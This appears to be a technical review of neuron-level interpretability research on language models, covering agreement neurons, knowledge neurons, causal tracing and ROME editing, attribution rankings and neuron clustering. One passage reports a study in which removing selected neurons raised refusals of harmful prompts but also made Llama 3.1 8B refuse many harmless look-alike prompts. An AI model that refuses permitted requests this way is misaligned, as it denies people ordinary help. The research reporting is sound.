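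Structures that were more alike by this measure generally shared more neurons. This pattern was clearest in layer 21 of 24 in GPT-2 medium. Transformer-XL fit the pattern less well. Its sentences with a singular noun in a relative clause shared more neurons with sentences that had a prepositional phrase than with those that had a plural noun in a relative clause. Finlayson and colleagues chose the best-fitting layer of each model, so other layers fit less well. In the top layer of the smallest GPT-2, the overlap was near zero.

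As a control, Mueller and colleagues also measured neurons' effects on common word pairs such as "coaxial cable". In multilingual BERT and in XGLM, a multilingual model that predicts the next word, the 30 neurons with the largest effects on agreement were almost never those with the largest effects on these word pairs. Agreement structures shared many neurons within English but far fewer across languages.

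Kryvosheieva and colleagues have since measured overlap in their seven models, although they picked neurons by differences in activation instead of indirect effects. They selected 1 percent of all neurons each time, so chance overlap would be about 1 percent. Different tests of subject-verb agreement shared 40 percent of their top neurons on average. Subject-verb agreement, determiner-noun agreement ("these books"), and agreement between pronouns and the nouns they refer to shared 15 to 23 percent with each other, but only 6 to 8 percent with grammatical phenomena that don't involve agreement.

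### Swapping a value and zeroing it

Zeroing a neuron, as in the LSTM study, removes its entire contribution, including the part that is the same for every sentence. Swapping in its value from another prompt changes only the part that differs between the two prompts. The two interventions can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the same neuron.

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, for example, Yavuz (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B to choose a country's capital from two options, and selected 12 MLP neurons that had a large effect when zeroed. Zeroing all 12 reduced the model's margin in favour of the right answer by 27 percent, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. But when Yavuz replaced the 12 neurons' values with their values from questions about other countries, the margin barely changed. Their activations were nearly constant across questions, typically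 around 2.5 in size and varying by 0.12. The margin depended on that constant contribution, but there was no evidence that it carried information about a particular country.

The opposite can also happen. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) describes English-specific neurons whose average activation on English text is close to zero and often slightly negative. Setting these neurons to zero keeps them within their normal range and does no detectable damage, whereas setting them to their average activation on text in other languages produces the full effect.

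Finlayson and colleagues ran both tests on the attention heads of GPT-2 small. Swapping had small effects with no consistent pattern. Zeroing identified the same head in the lowest layer for every structure. That head always attended to the second word of the prompt, which suggests a fixed routine more than knowledge of grammar.

Swapping is the better test of whether a neuron carries a concept, but the result depends on which contrasting prompts the researcher chooses in advance. A neuron that responds equally to "nurse" and "man" has no indirect effect, whatever else it does. The objection of Shafran and colleagues therefore applies here as well.

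### Why single effects do not add up

In GPT-2 small, changing all neurons together gave an effect of 112.3, which by definition equals the total effect. The effects of changing each neuron alone added up to 4.0. Vig and colleagues conclude that neurons amplify each other's effects.

Much of this gap may come from measuring effects as ratios. Suppose twelve neurons each independently multiply the ratio of "he" to "she" by 1.3, as the one in the example does. Their individual effects add up to 12 × 0.3 = 3.6. Together they multiply the ratio by $1.3^{12}$, or about 23, for an effect of 22. The joint effect is about six times the sum, even though the neurons don't influence each other.

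Yavuz used a logarithmic scale, on which the contributions of these twelve neurons would add up, and measured all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. For the capital questions, the sum of single effects predicted the effect of a subset almost perfectly ($R^2$ = 0.99). For groups that he selected on harder questions in three other models, the prediction was still good ($R^2$ between 0.84 and 0.90). But the joint effects in these groups were about a fifth smaller than the sums, so the neurons overlapped in their effects more than they amplified each other.

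The scale may not explain the whole gap in GPT-2. If many small effects multiply and their sum is 4.0, the joint effect should be at most $e^4 - 1$, or about 54, half of what Vig and colleagues measured. In GPT-2 large, a sum of 2.1 would give about 7, compared with a measured 97. But these figures are averages, which a few prompts with very large ratios can dominate, so it is hard to say how much true interaction remains.

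The same caution applies to their finding that attention heads work almost independently. Intervening on all heads together gave an effect within about 11 percent of the sum of the heads' individual effects. But the total effects in that test were around 1 or less, and when effects are small, multiplying them gives nearly the same result as adding them. For example, two successive increases of 5 percent make 10.25 percent.

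Some interactions would remain on any scale. As with the LSTM units, changing one neuron shows no effect if another can replace it. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) calls this *overdetermination* and warns that interventions systematically miss such causes.

Neurons can also have opposing effects. Mueller and colleagues ranked neurons by indirect effect and changed larger and larger groups. In multilingual BERT, the effect on simple sentences peaked at about 340, although the total effect was close to zero. A fairly small group of neurons strongly favoured the right verb form, and a much larger group weakly opposed it. A model's overall behaviour can therefore hide how sensitive some neurons are to grammar.

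### Locating a process and explaining it

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) object in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* that the findings of Finlayson and colleagues are "purely observational and largely preoccupied with layers and network depth" and do not explain how agreement happens.

"Observational" is the wrong word for experiments that overwrite a neuron's value and measure the result. But the complaint about explanation is fair, because a list of the top 5 percent of neurons in the upper-middle layers doesn't show what those neurons compute or which later parts of the model depend on them.

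Researchers can use the same kind of swap to trace a mechanism step by step, as Yao and colleagues did for subject-verb agreement in Pythia. They changed a neuron at the subject, then changed it again while holding fixed what one attention head received from that position. Any part of the effect that disappeared must have passed through that head.

Yao and colleagues also narrowed the head's contribution to a single direction. Swapping the activation along this direction moved the verb prediction 71 percent of the way towards the other grammatical number, about as far as swapping the head's whole output. Swapping the other 255 dimensions had almost no effect. After the head, some neurons promote the right verb form and others oppose it. The circuit also worked on relative clauses and on sentences from Wikipedia. These results explain how number gets from the subject to the verb, but not how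 the model computes the subject's number, which the researchers suspect happens in the lowest layer.

The results also depend on the kind of neuron studied. Vig, Finlayson and their colleagues studied the output dimensions of layers, where there is little reason to expect single dimensions to mean anything. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that circuits for agreement in Llama 3.1 8B were about 100 times smaller when they used MLP neurons than when they used dimensions of the MLP's output. With a better attribution method, about 200 MLP neurons reproduced the model's agreement behaviour almost completely. Agreement may therefore have looked more spread out in Finlayson and colleagues' study than it would have in MLP neurons.

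A model may contain several sets of components that can each perform the same task, which is a harder problem for the defender. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports two circuits for the same task that both reach perfect accuracy but overlap by only 4.1 percent.

Yavuz asked three models questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" and replaced the values of 12 neurons with their values from a run on the simpler question of who the main character is. The preferred answer changed from "Scar" to "Simba". This swap worked for 28 of 32 combinations of model and question. In 17 of those 28, at least two non-overlapping subsets of the 12 neurons could each change the preferred answer on their own. So a large indirect effect shows that a neuron can change the output, but not that the model has no other way to produce the same change.

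## Knowledge neurons and the storage of facts

Dai and colleagues argued in 2021 that a language model keeps a fact in a particular place, which isn't obvious if several different sets of neurons can each change the model's answer. They looked for the MLP neurons in BERT-base behind facts such as "the capital of Ireland is Dublin", found about four per fact, and called them *knowledge neurons*. The idea builds on reading an MLP layer as a lookup table, which could hold facts as well as patterns of wording.

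Dai and colleagues represented each fact as a subject (Ireland), a relation (capital) and an answer (Dublin). They counted BERT as knowing the fact if it correctly filled the blank in "The capital of Ireland is ___". They took their facts from PARAREL, a dataset in which experts wrote several templates for each relation. Keeping the 34 relations with at least four templates gave them 27,738 facts and 253,448 prompts, or about nine per fact. They considered only activations at the blank, where BERT predicts the answer, which left 36,864 candidates, one for each MLP neuron.

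### Adding up gradients

The gradient of the answer's probability with respect to a neuron's activation measures the effect of a tiny change in that activation. The gradient can be misleading when the probability is already close to 1, because a tiny change then has almost no effect, even if the neuron did much to raise the probability.

*Integrated gradients*, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, deals with this by adding up gradients along a path from a baseline to the actual value. Dai and colleagues used zero as the baseline. Let $\bar w_i$ be the actual activation of neuron $i$, and $P(\hat w_i)$ the probability of the correct answer when the neuron has the value $\hat w_i$. The neuron's attribution score is

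$$\mathrm{Attr}(w_i) = \bar w_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar w_i)}{\partial w_i}\, d\alpha \;\approx\; \frac{\bar w_i}{20} \sum_{k=1}^{20} \frac{\partial P(\tfrac{k}{20}\bar w_i)}{\partial w_i}$$

The sum on the right is the 20-step approximation they computed. For a neuron with an activation of 2, it averages the gradients at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 2.0, then multiplies the average by 2.

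For each prompt, the method keeps the neurons whose score is more than 0.2 times the highest score. To remove neurons that might respond to the prompt's grammar or wording, it then keeps only those that appear for a large enough share of the fact's prompts. This share starts at 70 percent and is adjusted in steps of 5 points until the average number of neurons per fact is between 2 and 5. The small number of knowledge neurons therefore results from how the method was set up and is not evidence that BERT concentrates facts in a few neurons.

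The filter would also fail to remove a neuron that promotes "Dublin" whenever "Ireland" is nearby, whatever the sentence is about, because every prompt about the Irish capital contains "Ireland" and has "Dublin" as its answer.

### One neuron alone or many together

The formula varies one neuron while the others keep their usual values. In that case the integral has an exact solution. By the chain rule, the derivative of $P(\alpha \bar w_i)$ with respect to $\alpha$ is $\bar w_i$ times the gradient, so

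$$\mathrm{Attr}(w_i) = \int_0^1 \frac{d}{d\alpha} P(\alpha \bar w_i)\, d\alpha = P(\bar w_i) - P(0)$$

This score is the drop in probability from zeroing the neuron. A single ablation would give it exactly, whereas 20 gradients only approximate it.

Scaling several neurons together gives a different result. Suppose the probability depends on two neurons as $P = \min(1, w_1 + w_2)$, and both have an activation of 1. Either neuron alone brings the probability to 1.

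| What moves from 0 to 1 | Gradient for $w_1$ in the first half | Gradient for $w_1$ in the second half | Score of $w_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only $w_1$, with $w_2$ fixed at 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both neurons together | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

In the first case, the sum never falls below 1, so the probability stays at 1 and the neuron scores 0. $w_2$ also scores 0, even though zeroing both neurons would reduce the probability to 0. In the second case, the probability rises until both neurons reach 0.5 and then stays level. Each neuron scores 0.5, and the two scores add up to the full change of 1. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review of attribution methods, calls an explanation with this property *complete*.

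The formula in Dai and colleagues' paper varies one neuron at a time, but to process a fact with nine prompts in 13.3 seconds, they must have scaled many neurons together, most likely one layer at a time. Varying 36,864 neurons separately, with 20 steps for each of nine prompts, would take about 6.6 million gradient calculations, or half a million per second, which is far more than their GPUs could do. If they scaled a whole layer at once, one backward pass would give the gradients for all its 3,072 neurons, and they would need only 2,160 passes. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) had already defined neuron scores along a path on which all activations in a layer change together.

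Joint scaling can give credit to neurons that back each other up, which single ablations miss. But if it scales only one layer at a time, a backup in another layer will still hide a neuron's effect. The scores also don't predict the effect of a single ablation. In the example, both neurons score 0.5, but zeroing either one alone changes nothing.

This search fits Shafran and colleagues' description of earlier methods well. It starts from a labelled fact and gives every neuron a separate score, although joint scaling lets each score depend on the neurons around it.

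### Zeroing and doubling

As a baseline, Dai and colleagues used each neuron's activation as its score and applied the same two filters.

| | Integrated gradients | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| Neurons that two facts with the same relation share | 1.23 | 2.85 |
| Neurons that two facts with different relations share | 0.09 | 1.92 |
| Change in the correct answer's probability after zeroing | −29.03% | −1.47% |
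| Change in the correct answer's probability after doubling | +31.17% | −1.27% |

The most active neurons are mostly the same from one fact to the next, and changing them hardly affects the answer. Selecting neurons by integrated gradients clearly works better. This method scores neurons while scaling them jointly. Scoring each neuron by its own ablation would have almost guaranteed that zeroing the selected neurons lowered the correct answer's probability, so the drop seen with joint scaling is a more independent result.

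The percentages are relative, so a probability of 0.60 would fall to about 0.43 after zeroing, and BERT may often still give the right answer. Two facts with the same relation share about 30 percent of their knowledge neurons. Those shared neurons probably carry information about the relation itself, such as capital or birthplace, since the two facts have little else in common.

The open-source project *knowledge neurons* repeated the experiment on a version of BERT that ignores capital letters and got broadly similar results. Zeroing the neurons affected unrelated facts slightly more than in the original experiment. The project's developers suspect that some of their "unrelated" prompts expressed the same fact in other words.

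Dai and colleagues also tested whether the neurons respond to text from the web. They collected 210,217 texts that contained both the subject and the answer of a fact, and blanked out the answer. For comparison, they took 266,020 texts selected only for containing the subject, and blanked out a random word. The knowledge neurons had an average activation of 0.485 on the first set and 0.019 on the second.

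These texts differ in more than whether they express the fact. The missing word is "Dublin" in the first kind but could be anything in the second, so neurons that help BERT predict "Dublin" in any context would show the same difference. The published examples are better evidence. The neurons for the Irish capital averaged 6.36 on "Our trip in Dublin, the capital and largest city of Ireland" but only 1.27 on a sentence calling Dublin the most iconic destination in Ireland, with "Dublin" missing from both. Dai and colleagues show only four such sentences for each of three facts, which is too few to settle whether the neurons are specific to the fact.

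### Rewriting and erasing facts

If knowledge neurons store facts, changing their values $v_i$ should change what BERT answers. To change a fact's answer from $t$ to $t'$, for example from Dublin to another city, Dai and colleagues replaced each neuron's value with

$$v_i - t + 8t'$$

where $t$ and $t'$ stand for the embeddings of the two words. They first removed neurons that at least 10 percent of the facts with the same relation had in common, to protect those other facts. BERT's answer changed in 48.5 percent of cases, and the new word became its top prediction in 34.4 percent. With the same number of random neurons, the figures were 4.7 and 0 percent.

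The experiment mostly tests when the neurons are active. Whatever $v_i$ contained before, a neuron that is active on the prompt now adds eight copies of the new word's embedding to the residual stream. Inserting an answer this way requires neurons that are strongly active on the right prompts, but they need not have supplied the old answer. Four random neurons are a weak baseline because they may hardly be active on those prompts. Neurons picked by the activation method would have been a stronger baseline, but Dai and colleagues don't report that comparison.

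They also tried to erase whole relations by setting to zero the values of the 20 neurons that appeared most often among a relation's facts. They measured the damage in *perplexity*, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among, so higher is worse. Perplexity rose from 1,450 to 2,996 for places of birth, but by only 1.1 percent for other relations. For places of work, it rose from 58 to 140, and by 10.1 percent for other relations.

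The erasure was selective, but in some cases BERT had little knowledge to erase. Before the intervention, its perplexity was already 1,450 on birthplaces and 2,279 on occupations, which means that it knew very few of either.

### The same search finds grammar

Niu and colleagues accept that the method finds neurons with an effect, but deny that the effect has much to do with knowledge. They used the same method to search BERT for a grammatical rule instead of a fact. The rule was that "this", "that", "these" and "those" must agree with the noun. They combined each of 283 determiner-noun pairs with 1,000 sentence contexts, and the search repeatedly found the same two neurons.

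The search found one neuron in layer 9, counting from 0, for every pair with "these" or "those". It found another in layer 10 for 93 percent of the pairs with "this" and 75 percent of those with "that". It found neither neuron for pairs of the opposite grammatical number. Zeroing the plural neuron lowered the probability of plural words, including words outside the search such as "both" and "several", and raised that of most singular words.

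The number of neurons is a poor basis for comparing grammar with facts, because the search always adjusts its threshold until few neurons remain. Niu and colleagues therefore added a measure that needs no threshold. They scale the attribution scores of each of $n$ prompts to a vector of length 1, place these vectors side by side in a matrix, and take its largest singular value $\sigma_1$:

$$R^2 = \frac{\sigma_1^2 - 1}{n - 1}$$

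For two prompts, $R^2$ is 1 when their patterns of scores are identical ($\sigma_1^2 = 2$) and 0 when the patterns don't overlap ($\sigma_1^2 = 1$). Grammatical number scored in the same range as the factual relations in PARAREL, and its neurons were in the same upper layers. This is good evidence that the search doesn't select specifically for facts. It doesn't rule out that some of the neurons store facts, because the lookup table could hold grammar as well.

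Niu and colleagues also found that editing the neurons seldom changes which word a model prefers. BERT preferred the correct determiner in all 1,000 test pairs before the edit and in 94.8 percent afterwards. In three other agreement tests, its accuracy fell by 2.0 to 2.7 points. For facts, they cite a 2023 evaluation of the editing method on two larger models, T5-XL and GPT-J, in which between 1.66 and 47.86 percent of edits succeeded.

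These figures are a problem for anyone who wants to edit models this way. They are weaker evidence about storage, since other neurons may hold copies, but they make it hard to argue that BERT stores the information in only two to five neurons.

In the same experiment, zeroing the plural neuron significantly lowered the probability of "scattered", a word that occurs more often with plural nouns but isn't strictly plural, since "scattered rioting" is correct English. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together, and that MLP neurons store "token expression patterns" instead of knowledge.

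However, a neuron that represented plurality perfectly would have the same effect. "Scattered" is more likely before a plural noun, and a model that predicts words well should use that. Separating the two explanations would require a word that often occurs with particular plural nouns but not with plurals in general.

### Causal tracing and edits to a whole layer

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) look for where GPT stores facts, using a form of mediation analysis they call *causal tracing*. They give the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in" and add random noise to the vectors of the subject, "The Space Needle", until the model no longer answers "Seattle". They then restore one internal state at a time to its original value. If the correct answer returns, that state carries information the answer depends on.

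In GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues traced the effect to MLPs in the middle layers, at the last word piece of the subject. Dai and colleagues had found most of their neurons in BERT's top layers, but they looked only at the blank, where BERT is about to give its answer. A model could look up a fact at the subject and express it at the end of the sentence, so the two findings need not conflict, although Niu and colleagues treat them as a contradiction.

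Meng and colleagues then tested their result by editing the MLP at that point, with a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). Very roughly, it adds a matrix of the form $u k^\top$ to a weight matrix $W$, so that

$$(W + u k^\top)x = Wx + (k \cdot x)\,u$$

An input $x$ that matches the subject's key $k$ now retrieves an additional vector $u$, which leads to the new answer. This edit involves the layer's neurons in combination, whereas the edit to knowledge neurons selects a few of them.

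The edits worked best at the last word piece of the subject, and generalised best to other wordings around layer 18, close to where tracing had found the strongest effect. Meng and colleagues took this as a sign that they understood where the model stores facts. Checking only whether the new answer appears is not enough to judge an edit. In their tests, ordinary fine-tuning of GPT-J produced the new answer every time, but the model then got nearly 90 percent of the prompts about similar subjects wrong.

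Niu and colleagues devised two stricter tests for ROME. In the first, they edited GPT-2 XL to give Rome instead of Ottawa as the capital of Canada, then prompted it with "Rome is the capital of". The model still answered "Italy" rather than "Canada". In the second, they edited the model to complete "To treat my toothache, I should see a" with "lawyer" instead of "dentist". When they replaced "toothache" with "tooth pain", the model answered "dentist" again. Edits succeeded on the original wording in at least 96 percent of cases, but far less often on these tests.

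Failing the synonym test is more damaging than failing the reversal test. After an edit makes Rome the capital of Canada, "Italy" is still a reasonable answer to the reversed question, because Rome really is the capital of Italy and the edit did not remove that fact. A model might also store the two directions of a relation separately. But if a change to "toothache" doesn't carry over to "tooth pain", the edit has changed how the model handles a particular word more than what it has stored about dentists.

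### Does a successful edit confirm the location?

Both groups used edits to support their claims about where facts are stored. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, argue that this inference is premature. An edit that works at the suggested place doesn't show that edits work better where the localisation is stronger, that the edit has to be made there, or that no other place would be better. Testing these claims requires edits at other places too. They found discrepancies between the places causal tracing identifies and the places where ROME edits succeed.

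Their argument also applies to knowledge neurons, since inserting an answer through four neurons shows only that those neurons can make the model output it. The argument doesn't settle whether tracing locates facts correctly, because a fact could be stored in one layer and still be overridden by an edit in another before the output.

Niu and colleagues agree with this reassessment of tracing but do not accept the conclusion that understanding a model's mechanism may not help people change its behaviour. They think the understanding was incomplete because both editing methods leave out attention, and they expect better control from studying the whole circuit that leads to an answer.

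### Knowledge neurons in larger models

Other researchers have kept the search method and tried to improve it. The original method needs a one-word answer, which excludes most questions people ask a chatbot. In *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025) rewrote questions as multiple-choice, so that Llama-2-7B only has to produce the letter of an option. They asked 552 school-exam questions in six subjects and 600 questions about facts in six languages.

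In Llama 2's gated MLPs, Chen and colleagues applied integrated gradients to the factor that doesn't pass through the gate's activation function, because this identified better neurons in their tests. They used 16 steps and the same threshold of 0.2 times the highest score.

Multiple-choice questions create a new problem, because neurons that promote the letter "B" will score highly on every question with that answer. To push such neurons down the list, Chen and colleagues multiply a neuron's attribution score by

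$$\log \frac{\text{number of questions}}{\text{number of questions that select the neuron} + 1}$$

With 500 questions, a neuron that appears for four gets a factor of 4.6, and one that appears for 249 gets 0.69. The method also removes any neuron that appears for more than 30 percent of the questions. Many of these common neurons were in the last layer and promoted option letters, punctuation marks or words like "and".

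About 13 neurons remained per exam question, and 15 per language question. Chen and colleagues tested these neurons by zeroing or doubling their activations, then dividing the average change in the correct answer's probability by the change for unrelated questions.

| Method | Exam subjects, doubled | Exam subjects, zeroed | Languages, doubled | Languages, zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 1.0 | 0.55 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
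| Adapted knowledge neurons | 1.0 | 1.0 | 6.7 | 1.8 |
| Query-relevant neurons | 4.4 | 5.6 | 41.2 | 36.0 |

For the exam subjects, the adapted version of Dai and colleagues' method found neurons that affected unrelated questions as much as the intended ones. The correction for common neurons clearly helps. But the unrelated questions came from other subjects or other languages, so a high ratio doesn't show that the neurons are specific to one fact. Neurons that help with Arabic in general would affect Arabic questions much more than French ones, and could produce a ratio like 41.2 even if they stored no birthplaces.

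The overlaps between neuron sets fit this interpretation. Sets for different languages shared 2 to 13 percent of their neurons, while sets for different school subjects shared 35 to 49 percent. Chen and colleagues suggest that one neuron often serves several subjects.

Altering the neurons changed whether the model answered correctly in 12.6 to 24.8 percent of cases, depending on the dataset and the intervention, compared with 1.4 to 16.0 percent for the adapted knowledge neurons. So even with the improved selection, most answers stayed as correct or incorrect as before, much as Niu and colleagues found for agreement in BERT.

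Chen and colleagues also tried to predict the model's answers to new exam questions using only the activity of the neurons linked to each school subject. The predictions were right for 96 percent of biology questions and 67 percent of chemistry questions, compared with 96 and 71 percent for the full model. This shows that the answers can be read from those neurons, but it doesn't show that the neurons supply them.

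The search is also slow. It took two minutes per question on three GPUs, and *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* cites the computation needed for repeated forward and backward passes as a reason to look for another method. Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga may have found a faster one in *Neuron Empirical Gradient*. They changed neurons one by one and observed that the model's output responded roughly linearly over a wide range of activations. If that holds, the gradient is about the same at every step, and a single slope multiplied by the activation can replace the integral.

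*The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) compared several methods for locating knowledge neurons and found that an adapted form of integrated gradients was the most precise. It used that method as the baseline in arguing that features are better units than neurons for studying facts.

### Attribution against simpler rankings

Dai and colleagues compared integrated gradients with only one other ranking. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) compared seven rankings in five Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. They define a "neuron" as one row of a weight matrix in an attention or MLP layer, which contains the weights that produce one output dimension. This definition includes MLP neurons but also many other dimensions. They remove a neuron by setting its row to zero.

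For each ranking, they removed the neurons it rated least important and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. A good ranking should do little harm this way. They then removed the neurons it rated most important, which should do a lot. They also checked how stable each ranking was, by comparing the versions they got from 8 and from 128 sample texts. Here are their results for Llama 3.1 8B, with 30 percent of neurons removed:

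| Ranking | Correlation between the two versions | Perplexity without the least important | Perplexity without the most important |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight size times input size (Wanda) | 0.9998 | 360,083 | 976,078 |
| Average activation | 0.994 | 139,874 | 930,749 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 97.8 | 1.40 million |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) | 0.913 | 830.4 | 8.32 million |
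| Integrated gradients and LRP combined | 0.945 | 66.1 | 1.54 million |

LRP assigns credit for the model's output by working backwards through the network, one layer at a time. Both attribution methods identified dispensable neurons far better than activation or weight size did, but even their best result left the model badly damaged.

The simpler rankings were almost perfectly stable but almost useless, so stability alone is not a reason to trust a list of neurons. The hallucination neurons that Cavus and colleagues studied changed from one sample of data to the next, which is a good reason to distrust them.

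Eswar and colleagues measure validity by the gap between the last two columns, which puts LRP first. Ranking the methods this way is questionable. Guessing uniformly among Llama 3's roughly 128,000 word pieces would give a perplexity of about 128,000, so the model is equally useless at 1.4 million and 8.3 million.

As a control, they removed random neurons, matching the number LRP had chosen from each layer. Perplexity was 459, better than the 830 from removing LRP's own choices. LRP's advantage over activation in this test therefore comes entirely from choosing the right layers. For integrated gradients, the same control gave a perplexity of 1,301, against 97.8 for the method's own choices, so that method also picks the right neurons within a layer.

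In a second experiment, the researchers looked for neurons involved in refusing harmful requests. They used LRP attribution to find neurons that pushed the model towards complying with harmful prompts but not with similar harmless ones, and removed them. In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised refusals of harmful prompts about hate and crime to between 82 and 95 percent, while the model refused at most 8 percent of the matching harmless prompts. Removing random neurons from the same layers was much less effective. In one comparison on crime, the model refused 26 percent of harmful prompts after random removal, against 93 percent after removal of the neurons found with LRP.

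Layers alone can't explain this result. But the edits also raised refusals from 30 percent to between 57 and 88 percent on a harder set of harmless prompts that look harmful, and lowered accuracy on school mathematics by 22 to 34 points.

Ranking neurons by activation made the model refuse less often, with refusals on hate falling from 49 to 12 percent. The comparison with the attribution methods isn't quite fair, because only they used the contrast between harmful and harmless prompts. Ranking neurons by the difference in activation between the two kinds of prompt would have better tested whether attribution itself explains the difference in results.

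Integrated gradients did better than the other attribution method in nine of ten comparisons on the two smallest Llama models, but the two methods were even on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. Their top 1 percent of neurons overlapped by only 3 to 6 percent, yet removing either set made the model refuse. Eswar and colleagues conclude that many different sets of neurons are sufficient, but do not claim that any of them is necessary. They did not test whether the same holds for facts. If it does, the neurons that Dai and colleagues found for the capital of Ireland are one of several sets that can change BERT's answer.

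## Grouping neurons by correlated activity

Dai and colleagues needed a labelled fact before they could look for its neurons. Researchers can also start without labels, by comparing how neurons' activations vary over a large body of text and interpreting the patterns afterwards. This lets them find neurons and groups that nobody had a label for.

### Neurons that recur in separately trained models

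When two networks learn the same task from different random starting points, a neuron in one may rise and fall on the same words as a neuron in the other, probably because that activity is useful for the task. The matching neurons can be at different positions, since neuron 12 of one network has no particular connection to neuron 12 of the other. In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018) ranked neurons by how closely their activity matched that of neurons in other networks.

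They trained 18 LSTM models on United Nations documents, three for each of five target languages and three that only reproduce the English input. A neuron here is one of the 500 dimensions in the top layer of the encoder, the part that reads the source sentence. If $x_i^m$ stands for the activations of neuron $i$ in model $m$ over all the words of a text, the neuron's score is

$$\mathrm{MaxCorr}(x_i^m) = \max_{j,\; m' \neq m} \left|\rho(x_i^m, x_j^{m'})\right|$$

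where $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation. Because of the absolute value, a neuron that is positive on plural nouns can match one that is negative on them. A stricter score, MinCorr, takes the best match in each other model and keeps the lowest. A neuron whose best matches in three other models are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 has a MaxCorr of 0.9 and a MinCorr of 0.3.

In an English–Spanish model, zeroing the top 50 neurons lowered translation quality by 15 to 20 points of BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100, while zeroing the bottom 50 lowered it by 2 to 3 points. Dalvi and colleagues, who used nearly the same score, also tried rankings that need only one model, such as ranking neurons by variance. These rankings shared less than 10 percent of their top 50 neurons with the cross-model ranking, and zeroing their top neurons did less damage, so comparing models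 finds important neurons that these simple statistics miss.

Many of the top neurons track a word's position in the sentence. In the English–Spanish model, position explains 92 percent of the variance in neuron 464 and 88 percent in neuron 342. Dalvi and colleagues show one position neuron whose activation is strongly negative at the start of a sentence, near zero in the middle and strongly positive at the end. Zeroing such a neuron gives every word the value of a mid-sentence word, so some of the lost BLEU points may come from false information about position.

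Other neurons respond to punctuation. In each of the 15 translation models, Bau and colleagues looked for the neuron that best separated words inside parentheses, quotes or brackets from words outside. It usually did much better than the second-best neuron, and in 13 models it was among the top 40 in MaxCorr's ranking.

One neuron in an English–Arabic model has a positive activation on present-tense verbs such as "recognizes" and a negative one on past-tense verbs such as "published". Its activation is negative on "held", so it doesn't rely only on the ending "-ed", but it is weakly positive on the noun "videos". Its closest counterparts in the French models reach a correlation of 0.69 in absolute value, while the best in the copying models reaches 0.33. A model can copy a sentence without working out its tense, so this difference supports the idea that neurons recur because the task requires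 them.

Bau and colleagues changed past tense to present in 67 percent of cases, and present to past in 49 percent, by setting the neuron that best predicted tense to a chosen value. Setting five neurons changed grammatical number in at most 37 percent of cases and gender in 21 percent. However, they had picked these neurons using labels for tense, number and gender. The ranking made without labels was more useful for finding neurons nobody had thought to look for, such as one that responds to numbers at the start of a sentence, as in a numbered list, but not elsewhere.

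MaxCorr takes a neuron's highest correlation with any of 8,500 candidates in 17 other models, so some high scores could be luck. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) added a baseline when comparing the MLP neurons of five separately trained copies of GPT-2. It subtracted each neuron's highest correlation with random mixtures of another copy's neurons from its highest correlation with a single neuron in that copy. The difference would be about zero if single neurons were no more meaningful than arbitrary directions.

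Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium (1.3 percent) exceeded the baseline by more than 0.5, compared with 4.16 percent in GPT-2 small. Gurnee and colleagues admit that this cut-off has no principled basis. The neurons above it usually had a clear interpretation, such as "the previous token contains a comma" or "this is a medical text".

Different copies may still represent the same information in different combinations of neurons. Bau and colleagues also searched for directions that two models shared. Removing five of these directions lowered the BLEU score by 15 points, about as much as zeroing 50 individual neurons. The top directions mostly identified particular words.

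### Clustering the neurons of one model

Cross-model correlation needs no concepts, but it scores neurons one at a time. *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models* (Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues, 2020) instead compares the neurons of a single model, the 9,984 output dimensions of BERT-base's layers, with each other and sorts them into groups.

They recorded every neuron's activation on about 44,000 tokens of text and calculated the correlation of every pair. They then converted each correlation into a distance:

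$$d(x, y) = 1 - |\rho(x, y)|$$

The clustering starts with each neuron in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters with the smallest average distance between their members. It stops when that distance exceeds a threshold $c_t$. Suppose neurons A and B have a correlation of 0.9, C has correlations of −0.8 with A and −0.7 with B, and D has a correlation of 0.1 with each of the others.

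| Merge | Average distance |
|---|---|
| A with B | 0.1 |
| C with {A, B} | (0.2 + 0.3)/2 = 0.25 |
| D with {A, B, C} | 0.9 |

A threshold of 0.2 gives the clusters {A, B}, {C} and {D}, and a threshold of 0.3 gives {A, B, C} and {D}.

Dalvi and colleagues then kept one random neuron from each cluster and trained new classifiers on those neurons for tasks such as part-of-speech tagging and sentiment analysis. With a threshold of 0.7, they could discard 85 percent of BERT's neurons and 92 percent of XLNet's with no loss in average accuracy.

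"Redundant" here means that a classifier reading the activations does as well without the neuron. BERT still computed all 9,984 values, so the result doesn't show that the model could work without 85 percent of them. Neurons in the same cluster also need not be near-copies. At a threshold of 0.7, two neurons can be grouped together with a correlation of only 0.3, which means that one explains 9 percent of the other's variance. A retrained classifier can often make up for missing inputs, so the 85 percent figure would be more informative if it were compared with the result for an equal number of neurons drawn at random.

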